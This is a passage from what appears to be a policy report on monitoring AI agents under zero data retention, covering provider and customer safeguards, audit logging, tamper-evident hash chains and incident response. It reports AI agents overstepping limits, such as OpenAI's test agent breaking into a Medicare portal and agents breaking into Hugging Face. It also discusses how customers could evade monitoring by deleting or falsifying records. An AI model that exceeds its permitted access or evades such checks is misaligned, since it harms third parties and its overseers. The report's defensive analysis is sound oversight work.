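1. The processor measures the software loaded into the isolated area and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
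2. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the measurement with a version it trusts. This step is called remote attestation.
3. If they match, the program encrypts the prompt so that only the isolated area can decrypt it.
4. The model produces its reply inside that area and sends it back encrypted.

A provider can still monitor text that is hidden from people, because a safety classifier can run in the same area and release only a short signal. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that this can provide strong safeguards without giving staff routine access to content. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because every change to a classifier changes the measurement that customers check, and a provider may need to change its classifiers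 within hours of discovering an attack.

The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that customers still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself. If a classifier can send a category out of the isolated area, the customer needs some assurance that it can't also send out a sentence from a contract.

### From the 30-day rule to Private Inference

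Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a report quoted by Metz, the company predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Customers complained on social media. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that companies said the rule made it difficult to use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic didn't extend the rule to its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

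OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August as a way to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. Axios contrasted the two companies in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Yet OpenAI accepted much of Anthropic's reasoning, since it too said that some serious risks appear only over many interactions. The two companies mainly disagreed about whether the provider had to hold the data.

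Thirteen days later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced EFS. OpenAI's preview probably didn't prompt the project, though it may have hurried the announcement. Bloomberg had reported in August that Anthropic was developing such a system, and Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers on the design.

Anthropic also let eligible customers use its Fable models with ZDR until EFS was ready. This was awkward because Anthropic had argued in June that these models needed retained data for safety. The exception covers only customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Established companies using a model internally probably pose less risk than unknown accounts. But someone could steal their keys, and Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time.

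EFS entered public beta on 23 November. Two days later, OpenAI announced a closed test of Private Inference, which uses confidential computing. On 2 December, Amazon and Anthropic added two more options. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), customers can now run Claude in their own data centres or use a version of Claude Managed Agents on Amazon Bedrock that keeps their agents within their AWS environment. The Bedrock version matters because Anthropic's own Managed Agents store sessions on Anthropic's servers.

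### What customers can use now

By early December 2026, eligible customers could use EFS in beta, but far fewer companies could use OpenAI's new systems. Private Safety Processing began rolling out in September, apparently to a small group, with no date for a wider launch, according to iXBT's Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI заборонить зловживати розмовами з ChatGT* lists the early testers as Microsoft, Glean, Databricks and Abridge.

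OpenAI had promised a technical white paper in September, but it doesn't appear to have published one. Customers and overseers need the technical details to judge OpenAI's claims about what its staff can see. OpenAI hasn't disclosed Private Inference's technical method, test customers, launch date or price, according to IT Home's Chinese-language report *迈出"全民隐私智能"第一步* (2026).

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | ZDR with single-request checks | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing | Private Inference |
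|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since June | Available to eligible customers | Public beta | Limited roll-out | Closed test |
| Where content sits | With Anthropic, or in the AWS or Google cloud | Provider keeps none after processing | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage | Isolated hardware during processing |
| Who holds the keys | Provider by default; some customers can use their own | No stored content to encrypt | Customer | Customer | Not public |
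| What software analyses | Many requests together | Each request separately | Many requests together | Related requests together | Not public |
| Who receives a flag | Anthropic, or the cloud company that runs the checks | Provider | Customer; Anthropic gets a limited alert | Customer; OpenAI gets a category and severity | Not public |
| Whether provider staff can read content | Approved reviewers can, for example after a flag | No, apart from the exceptions | No | No | No, by design |
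| Exceptions | Anthropic keeps flagged or legally required data longer | Illegal images at OpenAI; legal and misuse cases at Anthropic | Files, batch results and Managed Agents sessions fall outside it | OpenAI keeps flagged illegal images | Not public |
| Cloud partners | AWS, Google and Microsoft | Depends on the cloud service | AWS and Google; Microsoft to follow | Not specified | Not specified |

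On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests to the Messages API in a workspace set up for it. If the wholesaler uploads invoices through the separate Files API, EFS doesn't cover those files, even though it covers the planner's requests about them.

Two companies that both say they use EFS may have different protections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options. An overseer who wants to know whether Anthropic's staff can read a conversation should ask which of these the customer has turned on.

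Reports differ on how long EFS customers must keep their records. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported in September that customers could follow their own retention policies. When the beta opened in November, Metz reported that the 30-day requirement still applied. Her report is newer and includes an interview with the Anthropic executive responsible, so customers should plan on at least 30 days unless their agreement sets another period.

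### Whether data kept on Bedrock left AWS

The June rule also left customers unsure where Bedrock data would go. AWS then required a setting for Fable 5, "provider_data_share", that allowed AWS to share their data with Anthropic. But Anthropic's page about the 30-day rule says that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS.

That page is weak evidence of what applied in June, because Anthropic has revised it. The current text discusses Fable 5.1, which Anthropic added to its list of Covered Models on 31 August. The same passage in a July copy included only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The statement about Bedrock may also have been added later.

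The companies now agree that the data stays in AWS. The same is true under EFS, where AWS runs the safeguards on Bedrock and the whole data flow stays within its environment, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The conflict most likely arose because AWS first obtained permission to share data and later settled on an arrangement that didn't need that permission.

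The old setting shows that AWS had permission to share content with Anthropic, but not that it did. A customer that used Fable 5 on Bedrock during the summer should ask AWS whether it shared any content, and for which dates, because the current documentation doesn't include this information.

### The case for keeping the text, and for keeping it private

The providers' case for keeping data rests on attacks like those described earlier, in which each request looks harmless alone. A provider that discards each request after checking it may never have enough evidence at once to detect such an attack, even if all the evidence passes through its systems. Keeping data can also protect customers by helping the provider notice that someone has stolen a key.

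Access to content also helps a provider improve its checks. After the 2025 extortion campaign, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that kind of attack. Under EFS, Anthropic doesn't use the stored content to train classifiers, and its staff can't read a missed case to find out why the software missed it. Anthropic may therefore learn much less from attacks on EFS customers, unless those customers share what they find.

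Customers' strongest argument is that they may have no right to hand over the text. Anthropic heard from companies whose work includes privileged legal material, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, which are governed by strict rules on who may see them. A law firm owes its client confidentiality even if it trusts Anthropic. Adding another company that stores data can also require a business to notify all its own customers and change contracts.

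Data that a provider keeps can also end up in court. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats, as *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes. A provider that never stores the data can't hand it over or have it stolen. If the customer stores the text instead, a court can still order the customer to produce it, but the customer would know about the order and could contest it.

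Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose membership includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on the design of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they specified who would hold the data and keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look. Wells Fargo says its logs stay in an environment it manages, under its own keys. These endorsements appeared in Anthropic's announcement, months before the public beta, so they show that the design met customers' demands but not that it detects attacks well.

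Customer-held monitoring balances oversight and confidentiality better than ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) does, because it compares requests over time without requiring provider staff to read confidential work. Provider-held retention still makes more sense for accounts the provider knows little about, because the provider can't rely on those customers to investigate a flag honestly.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

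An honest customer has every reason to investigate a flag, whether it points to a thief or to one of its own employees.

Suppose the wholesaler's managers are running a fraud. The software finds a suspicious pattern and sends a Safety Case to a security team that reports to those managers. The team tells Anthropic it was a false alarm. Anthropic has an alert with a category and some transcript identifiers, but it can't read the conversations to check the team's claim.

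Anthropic's real-time checks would still work, and it could still notice when the same account keeps producing alerts and "false alarm" reports. It can also refuse EFS to organisations it doesn't trust. This screening probably prevents many problems, but a large, respected company can still have a dishonest department.

Because the customer controls the storage and the keys, a dishonest one could also delete records before a scan or block the software's access. A provider could respond by suspending any account whose records it can't scan. To detect deletions, it could keep a fingerprint of each record, which would show that a record was missing without revealing its contents. Neither company has documented these safeguards as part of its scheme, so an overseer should ask about them.

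### When misuse spans several customers

Storing each customer's data separately makes it harder to connect activity across companies. Suppose a criminal steals keys from five customers and sends 40 suspicious requests with each, and the monitoring software raises an alert when it finds 100 in a month. Scanning each customer's text separately would not trigger an alert, because each scan would find only 40 requests, while a provider that held all the text would find 200.

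The numbers are invented, but the problem matters because Anthropic justified its original rule partly by the need to compare accounts. Both companies say their new systems are meant to help with misuse that involves several accounts. But one customer can have many accounts, so this doesn't necessarily mean the software can combine different customers' records, which are stored under different keys.

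The scans could instead send the provider a count of suspicious requests even when it was too low for an alert, so that the provider could add up the five counts. But the provider would also receive counts from honest security companies, and it couldn't tell from category and severity alone which counts came from the same criminal. A more detailed signal would let the provider link those counts more reliably but would reveal more about customers' work.

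Some useful evidence doesn't depend on the text, such as the payment methods, timing and internet addresses that Anthropic used to trace the campaigns to copy its models. A provider that runs the model itself still has much of this information under ZDR. Those campaigns relied heavily on fraudulent accounts, which would be unlikely to qualify for EFS, so the new scheme may not make that threat much harder to detect.

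Cloud partners divide the evidence further. AWS and Google run the EFS safeguards for the models they host, and Anthropic runs them on its own platform. An attacker who used stolen keys on all three platforms would leave part of the pattern with each company, and possibly none of them would see enough to act unless they shared signals.

### Appeals without the content

A provider may suspend an account because of a safety signal and then hear from the customer that the work was legitimate. For example, a security company might have been testing a client's network with permission. The flagged transcript, the client's contract and the test results could all support the company's explanation, but the provider can't read them unless the company shares them.

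OpenAI lets customers choose whether to share relevant information when they appeal. This protects confidentiality, but it also lets them select the evidence. A dishonest company could show that it had permission to test one network and leave out its attack on another. An honest law firm might be unable to share anything without its client's consent. When a customer refuses to share, the provider would have to decide how suspicious to be, since either kind of customer could refuse.

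False alarms make this problem common. In the earlier example of 10 million runs, more than half of the flags that remained after two checks were wrong. If the provider suspends accounts automatically, an honest customer may lose its agent while it prepares an appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given little detail about how it would handle false alarms.

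The customer could give an independent reviewer temporary access to the flagged conversations, under a duty of confidentiality, and the reviewer would tell the provider only whether the work broke its rules. If the provider had kept fingerprints of the original requests, the reviewer could also confirm that the customer hadn't altered them. This would take time and money, and some customers couldn't agree to it, but the provider would no longer have to choose between reading confidential text and accepting the customer's word.

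## Collecting records from the customer's side

An independent reviewer who reads a flagged conversation still sees only what passed through a model. The customer's systems can record the rest of the run, including what each tool did, who approved it, which other companies' models took part and what the outcome was. An overseer could use these records to answer most of the questions about the wholesaler's $7,400 payment that provider A can't, as long as the wholesaler keeps them and the overseer has some reason to believe them.

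### The 2024 proposals

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It presents these as options that need more research and doesn't call for adopting them immediately.

An agent identifier lets outsiders see that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. When the wholesaler's agent pays an invoice, the identifier could be a header in the payment instruction, where the bank would see it. This makes it more public than the identifiers in API requests, which are meant for the provider. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" to the identifier. The card could list the underlying model's test results, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. If people reported an agent for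 financial scams, a regulator could look up its card and ask the company that runs the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can pause them. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap, because the software has to decide immediately. Nobody needs to store the text afterwards. The wholesaler's $5,000 limit is a simple version.

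Activity logs let investigators reconstruct events afterward. They can hold anything from short summaries to every input and output. Chan and colleagues point out that some logs may need to long outlast the agent, because harm can take a while to appear. If an auditor noticed the wrong bank details eight months after the payment, a provider that deletes requests after 30 days would probably have nothing to check.

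Most of the paper assumes that one company runs the agent, or at least its model, and can see everything that goes in and out. The invoice agent doesn't fit this assumption well, because providers A and B each see only part of that traffic. The paper does cover agents that users assemble from several companies' systems, but it proposes mainly cloud companies and tool owners as their overseers. It discusses organisations like the wholesaler, which run the harness, less. In its March 2026 letter to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Anthropic calls the harness the natural place for logging because every action passes through it.

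### What tracing tools record

Many toolkits for building agents can already produce traces, often in the OpenTelemetry format. A trace is made up of spans. Each span records one operation, when it started and ended, and any larger operation it was part of. OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for naming the fields, so that a company can combine records from different toolkits.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for an agent's name, version, model and conversation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers tool executions, with fields for the tool's name, the call's identifier, the arguments and the result. Toolkits can fill in many of these fields automatically. But tools often run in the customer's own code, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to record tool executions themselves where a toolkit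 doesn't. Without that added recording, the wholesaler could have a trace of all twelve model requests but no span for the payment.

Even a complete trace may reveal little about what the agent did. OpenTelemetry treats prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results as sensitive, so toolkits following its conventions leave them out unless the customer opts in. By default, the wholesaler's trace could show that the payment tool ran for two seconds without an error, but not how much it paid or to whom. As of April 2026, the conventions' fields for tool executions also didn't include one for a human approver. The wholesaler would have to add its own, and another company would probably give it a different name.

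The provider name field can also be wrong. Many companies offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so a toolkit may record "openai" when another company's model replied. An overseer who relied on that field could ask the wrong company for records. The model's name and the server address in the same span may show the mistake.

These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in each of the last five versions it covers, including a new name for the provider field. Existing toolkits are supposed to keep using the old names until the customer switches, so two agents at the same company may record the same fact under different names.

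Monitoring services can add stricter rules. Honeycomb, for example, requires a conversation identifier on every span in an agent conversation and uses it to group traces. This would link the wholesaler's traces when the clerk takes so long to approve a payment that the harness starts a new one. A gateway can also produce a consistent record of each model request, whichever provider receives it, but the harness still has to record the approval and the payment.

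### What Anthropic's compliance feed leaves out

Providers also give customers records of account activity, which are easy to mistake for records of agent activity. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API*, published in March 2026, announced that the company had opened its Compliance API to customers of its API platform. They can use it to retrieve records of logins, new API keys, changed settings and file downloads, but it doesn't log what anyone sent to a model or what the model replied.

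Customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for office staff, get much more. According to Help Net Security's *Security tools can now scan Claude Enterprise chats and uploads*, their Compliance API feed includes conversations, uploaded files and the prompts, responses and tool calls from Claude Code sessions. More than 100 security and compliance vendors have connected their products to the API. Because the records available depend on the kind of customer, an overseer who hears that a company "has the Compliance API" needs to ask which kind it is.

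Coverage can vary within one company too. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains that Claude Code sessions don't appear if the developer signs in with an API key or uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The transcripts that do exist omit the model's reasoning and the definitions of the agent's tools.

The feed would help the wholesaler most if someone stole an API key. It could show who created the key and from which internet address, since Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* lists both among the recorded details. Anthropic keeps these events for six years, and customers can usually retrieve them within a minute. The feed wouldn't show the $7,400 payment.

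An entry recording that a user viewed a chat means only that an app loaded it, possibly in the background. Some entries are recorded under a user's name when an automated Anthropic process acted on that person's behalf. An investigator who took either kind of entry literally could wrongly accuse someone of reading or changing something.

According to Anthropic's *Compliance API*, Claude Code and Cowork can send OpenTelemetry data to a system the customer runs. The document also describes inference hooks, which send each prompt they cover to the customer's security server before the model receives it. The server can refuse the prompt. These hooks are close to the real-time monitoring that Chan and colleagues described, with the customer in charge. But they check a prompt before the model generates a payment request, so a rule about payments still belongs in the harness.

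### One record for the payment

The wholesaler could write one record for each of its twelve requests and include any tool call that followed. The table shows an invented record for request 10, in which the planner asked for the payment.

| Field | Value | Whether provider A would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | inv-20261204-017 | Only if the harness sends it |
| Step | 10 | Not reliably |
| Parent step | 6 (supplier check) | Not reliably |
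| Agent version | invoice-planner 3.2 | Only if the harness sends it |
| Model | Model name and the reply's identifier | Yes |
| Tool | send_payment, version 14 | The name, but not which code ran |
| Arguments | $7,400 to supplier 4471, or a hash of this | Yes, as the model wrote them |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment, with a reference number | Only what the harness reports |
| Approver | clerk-07 | No |
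| Time | Call 14:21:05, approval 14:31:40, payment 14:31:42 | Only when requests arrived and replies left |
| Environment | Production | No |

The parent step shows how the parts of the run connect. The sub-agent's first request, step 7, would also have step 6 as its parent, which would record a link that provider A can't see, the one between the planner and the sub-agent. The three requests to provider B would have step 1 as their parent. With these fields, an investigator could rebuild the whole run without comparing any text.

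The agent version matters because developers often change prompts and tools. An investigator who doesn't know the version might test the current agent, find that it handles the invoice correctly, and miss a fault that existed at the time.

If the wholesaler deducts a discount before paying, the record should also contain the amount it sent to the bank. It could include a copy of what the clerk saw on her screen, because "Approved by clerk-07" means little if the screen showed a different supplier.

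If the arguments are too sensitive to keep in the log, the wholesaler can log a hash of them instead, which an investigator can later check against the originals. Someone could still work out the arguments by guessing, as with hashed email addresses, so the wholesaler should mix a secret key into the hash and reveal the key only to the investigator.

Even after accepting a payment, the bank could reject the transfer the next day, or an accountant could reverse it a month later, so a record of the acceptance doesn't show the final effect. The wholesaler could put the run's identifier in the payment reference, so that it appears on the bank statement beside what happened to the money. An investigator could then find the bank entry from the run's record, or the run's record from the bank entry.

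### What the records cost

Logging costs depend mostly on how much text each record contains. Suppose a large customer completes one million runs a day with 12 records each. A record like the one above might take 1 KB without the prompts and outputs, for a total of 12 GB a day. Including them might increase each record to 80 KB and the total to 960 GB a day.

| What the customer keeps | Storage per day | Storage per year |
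|---|---|---|
| Metadata for every run (1 KB a record) | 12 GB | 4.4 TB |
| Full content for every run (80 KB a record) | 960 GB | 350 TB |
| Metadata for every run and full content for 5% | 60 GB | 22 TB |

The 80 KB figure may be low for long-running agents. Agent requests on OpenRouter averaged about 48,000 tokens, or roughly 190 KB of text at four characters a token. Most of that is history the harness has already sent, so a customer could save a lot of space by storing only what is new at each step.

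These costs are not a good reason for a small company to go without records. If the wholesaler processes forty invoices a day, it writes 480 records. Even at 80 KB each, they take up about 38 MB a day, or 14 GB a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Reading the records is harder than storing them. At ten seconds each, checking the large customer's 12 million daily records would take more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that monitoring and other conventional ways to control someone who acts on another's behalf might not work for agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. In practice, software would have to choose which records people read, and most records would matter only if something went wrong.

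### Choosing what to keep and who receives it

As a middle option between logging everything and logging only metadata, OpenTelemetry lets customers store the content separately and put a reference to it in the trace. It recommends this for live systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, because the customer can set different access rules for the trace and the content. The wholesaler's engineers could use the trace to fix faults, while only an auditor could open the invoices.

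A customer that keeps only a sample of its records should sample whole runs. If it kept each record with a 10% chance, the chance of having every record from a 12-record run would be about one in a trillion. Even a sample of whole runs misses most rare events, so most customers would do better to keep metadata for every run, and full content for a random sample of runs and for every run that moves money, deletes data or ends in an error. A run may not meet any of those conditions until it ends, so the harness has to hold its content until then.

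Even without a legal duty, customers may keep logs voluntarily, because a contract requires it, or in exchange for access to something risky. Chan and colleagues favour exploring voluntary standards, which would let companies learn where logging helps before anyone writes rules. They acknowledge that these standards might not reveal malicious use. A contract would cover more customers, but the provider couldn't easily tell whether a customer was complying until it asked for the records.

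Making logs a condition of riskier access seems the most promising of these options. A provider could require them for agents that use its most capable models, much as Anthropic already requires data retention for its own. This would fit Anthropic's view that safeguards such as audit logs should depend on what an agent can reach and do. Tool owners could also set conditions. The bank, for instance, could accept automatic payments only from agents that carry an identifier and keep a log. It could enforce this more easily than provider A because it can refuse the payment itself.

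The customer and provider also have to agree on when the provider sees these records. If the wholesaler sent its full log every day, provider A could learn which payments had a human approver and use that to improve its checks. But it would also receive records of the wholesaler's dealings with its bank and provider B, most of which it would never need. If the wholesaler sent records only on request, it would reveal much less but would have time to change them before sending them.

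The wholesaler could instead routinely send a few facts about each run, such as whether it was a test, whether a person approved the payment and whether the payment went through. Provider A would request the rest of the run's records only after an alert. If Anthropic had received such facts from its customers, it wouldn't have had to estimate human involvement from the text of single tool calls. A dishonest customer could still report approvals that never happened, so provider A should check these reports before relying on them.

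### Missing and altered records

Records can be missing for innocent reasons. A developer may have forgotten to add logging to a tool, the logging program may have crashed, or the customer may have deleted old data on schedule. Logging may also have started too late. Anthropic's Activity Feed, for instance, contains almost nothing from before the customer first enabled it.

Exporting records can also create gaps. Anthropic warns that its feed provides no total count or checksum, that the same event may arrive twice, and that a late event may be missing from a period the customer has already collected. It advises customers to collect overlapping periods and remove the duplicates. An investigator should therefore query the feed again before treating a missing event as suspicious.

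For important actions, the harness can prevent some gaps by writing a record before it acts. Before paying $7,400, for example, it would log the planned payment. It would pay only after confirming that the record was saved, and then log the result. The drawback is that any action handled this way has to stop when the log is down. That is probably acceptable for payments, but not for every database search.

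Someone may also turn logging off on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, switching the feed off in the developer console records a final event showing who did it and when. Customers would do well to record the same event in their own logs, since a two-hour gap is much harder to interpret when the log doesn't show who turned it off.

Altered records are harder to deal with, because the wholesaler controls its own log. Anthropic recommends storing a hash of each exported record along with details of where it came from. This helps against accidental damage and careless edits, but if the hashes are stored with the records, anyone who can change a record can also replace its hash.

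A customer can make its log tamper-evident by linking the hashes and sharing some of them with an outsider:

1. For each new record, the logging program computes a hash of the record combined with the previous record's hash.
2. It saves this hash with the new record.
3. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor or provider A.
4. During an investigation, the auditor recomputes the hashes from the records and compares them with the ones received earlier.

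If someone later changed the approver in the payment record, that record's hash and every hash after it would change, and the log would no longer match the auditor's copy of the hashes. The auditor would hold only these short codes, which reveal nothing about the invoices. Someone could still rewrite records from the past hour before their hashes went to the auditor.

This method shows whether anyone changed a record after writing it, but not whether the record was true. If the harness approved every payment automatically and logged each one as "clerk-07", all the hashes would match. They would also match if the harness never wrote a record at all.

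An investigator can find some of these problems by comparing the log with records the wholesaler doesn't control. The reply identifiers in the log should match the nine replies that provider A produced, if provider A kept a list of them. The payments should match the bank's ledger. A payment on the ledger with no record in the log would need an explanation, though a person may have made it by hand. No outside record would show whether the clerk approved the payment, so the investigator would have to ask her.

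### Surveillance, trade secrets and concentration of power

As agents do more of people's work, records about agents reveal more about people. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than humans because so much agent activity passes through a few companies, and that governments or those companies could abuse this visibility. The wholesaler's managers could also use its log to see how long the clerk spent on each approval.

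Recording how long the clerk takes to approve each payment can help detect what Anthropic calls "consent fatigue", in which people see so many approval requests that they click through them out of habit. If she approved 200 payments in three seconds each, the log would show that the $5,000 limit had stopped working as a safeguard. But her managers could also use those times to rank her against her colleagues.

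The paper responds mainly by proposing limits on how much detail people can see and how many records they can open. Most people with access would get totals, or records without names. An investigator who needed a name would have to give a compelling reason, and an independent adjudicator might have to agree. The paper cites a US financial regulator that collects identifying details only from traders above a certain size. It also suggests data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the records.

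The wholesaler could do something similar by storing the list that matches "clerk-07" to a name separately from the log. It could also record who reads the log, as Anthropic does for queries to its compliance feed. These sensible protections depend on different people controlling the log and the list. In a small firm where one manager controls both, they do little to protect the clerk.

Trade secrets raise a similar problem, because a full log shows a company's suppliers, prices and carefully written prompts. Real-time monitoring avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require anyone to store the text. Hashes and separate storage help protect the records that are still kept. But a competitor could learn from metadata alone how often the wholesaler pays each supplier. And no one can tell from a hash that an amount looks wrong, so the wholesaler still needs a readable copy somewhere.

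The concern about power applies mainly to public agent identifiers. If banks and websites accepted only agents from certified companies, people would have to use those companies even if the companies logged too much or served some users badly. A business that built its own agent might find that no bank would deal with it. Anthropic says in its letter that website owners should be able to tell when an agent is acting for a user, but that identity standards should serve "accountability, not gatekeeping". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this, since it sells agents that need access to other companies' websites.

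Chan and colleagues propose making identifiers easy for anyone to obtain. They follow the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates for secure websites and helped make secure connections common. Open-source software could add an identifier to any agent, and an independent body could certify it. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and focusing on businesses rather than individuals.

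Alternatively, courts and regulators could take good records into account when deciding who is liable for harm, without requiring anyone to turn unidentified agents away. The wholesaler could then run its agent without an identifier or a log, but would be in a weaker legal position if a payment went to a fraudster. This would give honest companies a reason to keep records. It would do little to deter a criminal who expects never to be found, and who could have an agent use the bank's website as a person would, without an identifier.

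## Responding to an incident when the evidence is divided

When an agent causes harm, several organisations may each hold part of the evidence, and some will delete their part within weeks. Responders have to stop the harm, save the records and find out what happened, often before they know which companies were involved.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent paid the $7,400 to a fraudster on 4 December. On 28 December, the real supplier calls to ask why nobody has paid its invoice. The wholesaler's accounts show a completed payment that the clerk approved, so the supplier seems to be mistaken until someone compares the bank details.

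### Receiving the report and finding the account

The people who first notice an incident often know the least about the agent. The supplier knows only that its money hasn't arrived, and has no reason to contact a model provider. Even an expert victim may not know whom to call. Scientific American reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent was attacking it but not which model the agent used.

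In the invoice case, the wholesaler can find the run in its log and send provider A the identifier of the reply that contained the payment call. Provider A can then look up the account, if it kept that identifier. If the request went through a gateway or Amazon Bedrock, the wholesaler should also contact the gateway's operator or Amazon, because provider A may have only the gateway's name or nothing at all.

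Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that an incident report include the exact versions of the model and the agent, a description of each tool, and the time of the event with its time zone. Whoever writes the report can redact private text and let investigators ask for it later.

### Preserving records before they expire

If provider A keeps requests for 30 days, its copies from 4 December expire on 3 January, six days after the supplier's call. The wholesaler should immediately ask for a hold, which exempts chosen records from scheduled deletion. Provider A may be unable to pick out the run's nine requests from the 360 that the wholesaler sent that day, so it should hold all 360.

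Each company can save only its own records, so the wholesaler has to ask provider A, provider B and the bank separately. Under zero data retention, provider A would have little to save beyond its classifiers' results, and the wholesaler's log might contain the only copy of the conversation. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs longer when an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

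The wholesaler should also save the agent, including its prompts, its settings and the payment tool's code, along with the original scan of the invoice. Developers often fix a fault as soon as they hear about it, and investigators may then be unable to reproduce it. If the wholesaler is a suspect, provider A should save its own records before contacting it, because a warning would give the wholesaler time to delete evidence.

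### How the Medicare incident took 84 days to report

Incidents can stay hidden for much longer than 30 days. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. The company was running its own agent in an internal test, not one built by a customer.

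Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent got the portal's server to carry out its instructions and read parts of internal program files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

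OpenAI discovered the break-in around 11 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. By then, any copy with a 30-day retention limit would have been deleted more than three weeks earlier. OpenAI could still find the activity because it had kept records of its own runs. If a customer had built the agent, OpenAI might have had nothing left to search, and the customer's logs would have been the best hope of finding the activity.

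Another four weeks passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's summary of press coverage, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), reports that OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

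The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI emailed its notice to an inbox for public tips, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff read it on the afternoon of 11 September and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but Bot Mutiny reports that the agency didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had also missed the break-in in June, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why.

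### Containing the agent

If the agent is still making payments, stopping them can't wait until every company has saved its records. The table compares the main ways to stop payments, with rough estimates of their speed based on how the systems work.

| Measure | Who can use it | Speed | What may continue | Harm to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own stop control | Wholesaler | Seconds, once someone decides | Payments already with the bank | Can be limited to one agent or run |
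| Revoking an API key | Wholesaler or provider A | Minutes | Agents using another key or provider | Stops every program that shares the key |
| Suspending the account | Provider A | Minutes, after a decision that may take far longer | Agents using another provider | Stops all the wholesaler's work with provider A |
| Blocking a pattern, such as the fraudster's account number | Provider A | Hours, to write and test a rule | Requests that avoid the pattern | Small for the wholesaler, but may affect other customers |
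| Refusing the action | Bank or another tool owner | Seconds, if the action hasn't gone through | Everything else the agent does | Only the refused actions |

An honest customer should normally use its own stop control first, because that control can stop the harness and the payment tool as well as the model. Provider A can only stop its model from replying. If the wholesaler's harness switches to another provider when one fails, the run may continue with provider B's model.

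The wholesaler has to build this control before an incident, and somebody has to be on duty to use it. An abrupt stop can also cause harm. If the wholesaler cuts off the agent after it sends a payment but before the payment appears in the accounts, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the agent may pay it again after a restart. A safer control would block new payments while letting the harness record those already sent.

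The right measure also depends on who is responsible. If a thief has the wholesaler's API key, revoking the key stops the thief, and the wholesaler can continue with a new one. If the wholesaler's managers are running the fraud, they won't use their stop control, so provider A would have to suspend the account.

Fast detection doesn't guarantee fast containment. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found agents acting outside the limits of its own cybersecurity test and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. In OpenAI's September incident, a person began reviewing the alert within about 20 minutes. But OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. Both organisations were running the agents themselves. A provider would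 probably need longer with a customer's agent, because it would first have to find out whether the activity was legitimate.

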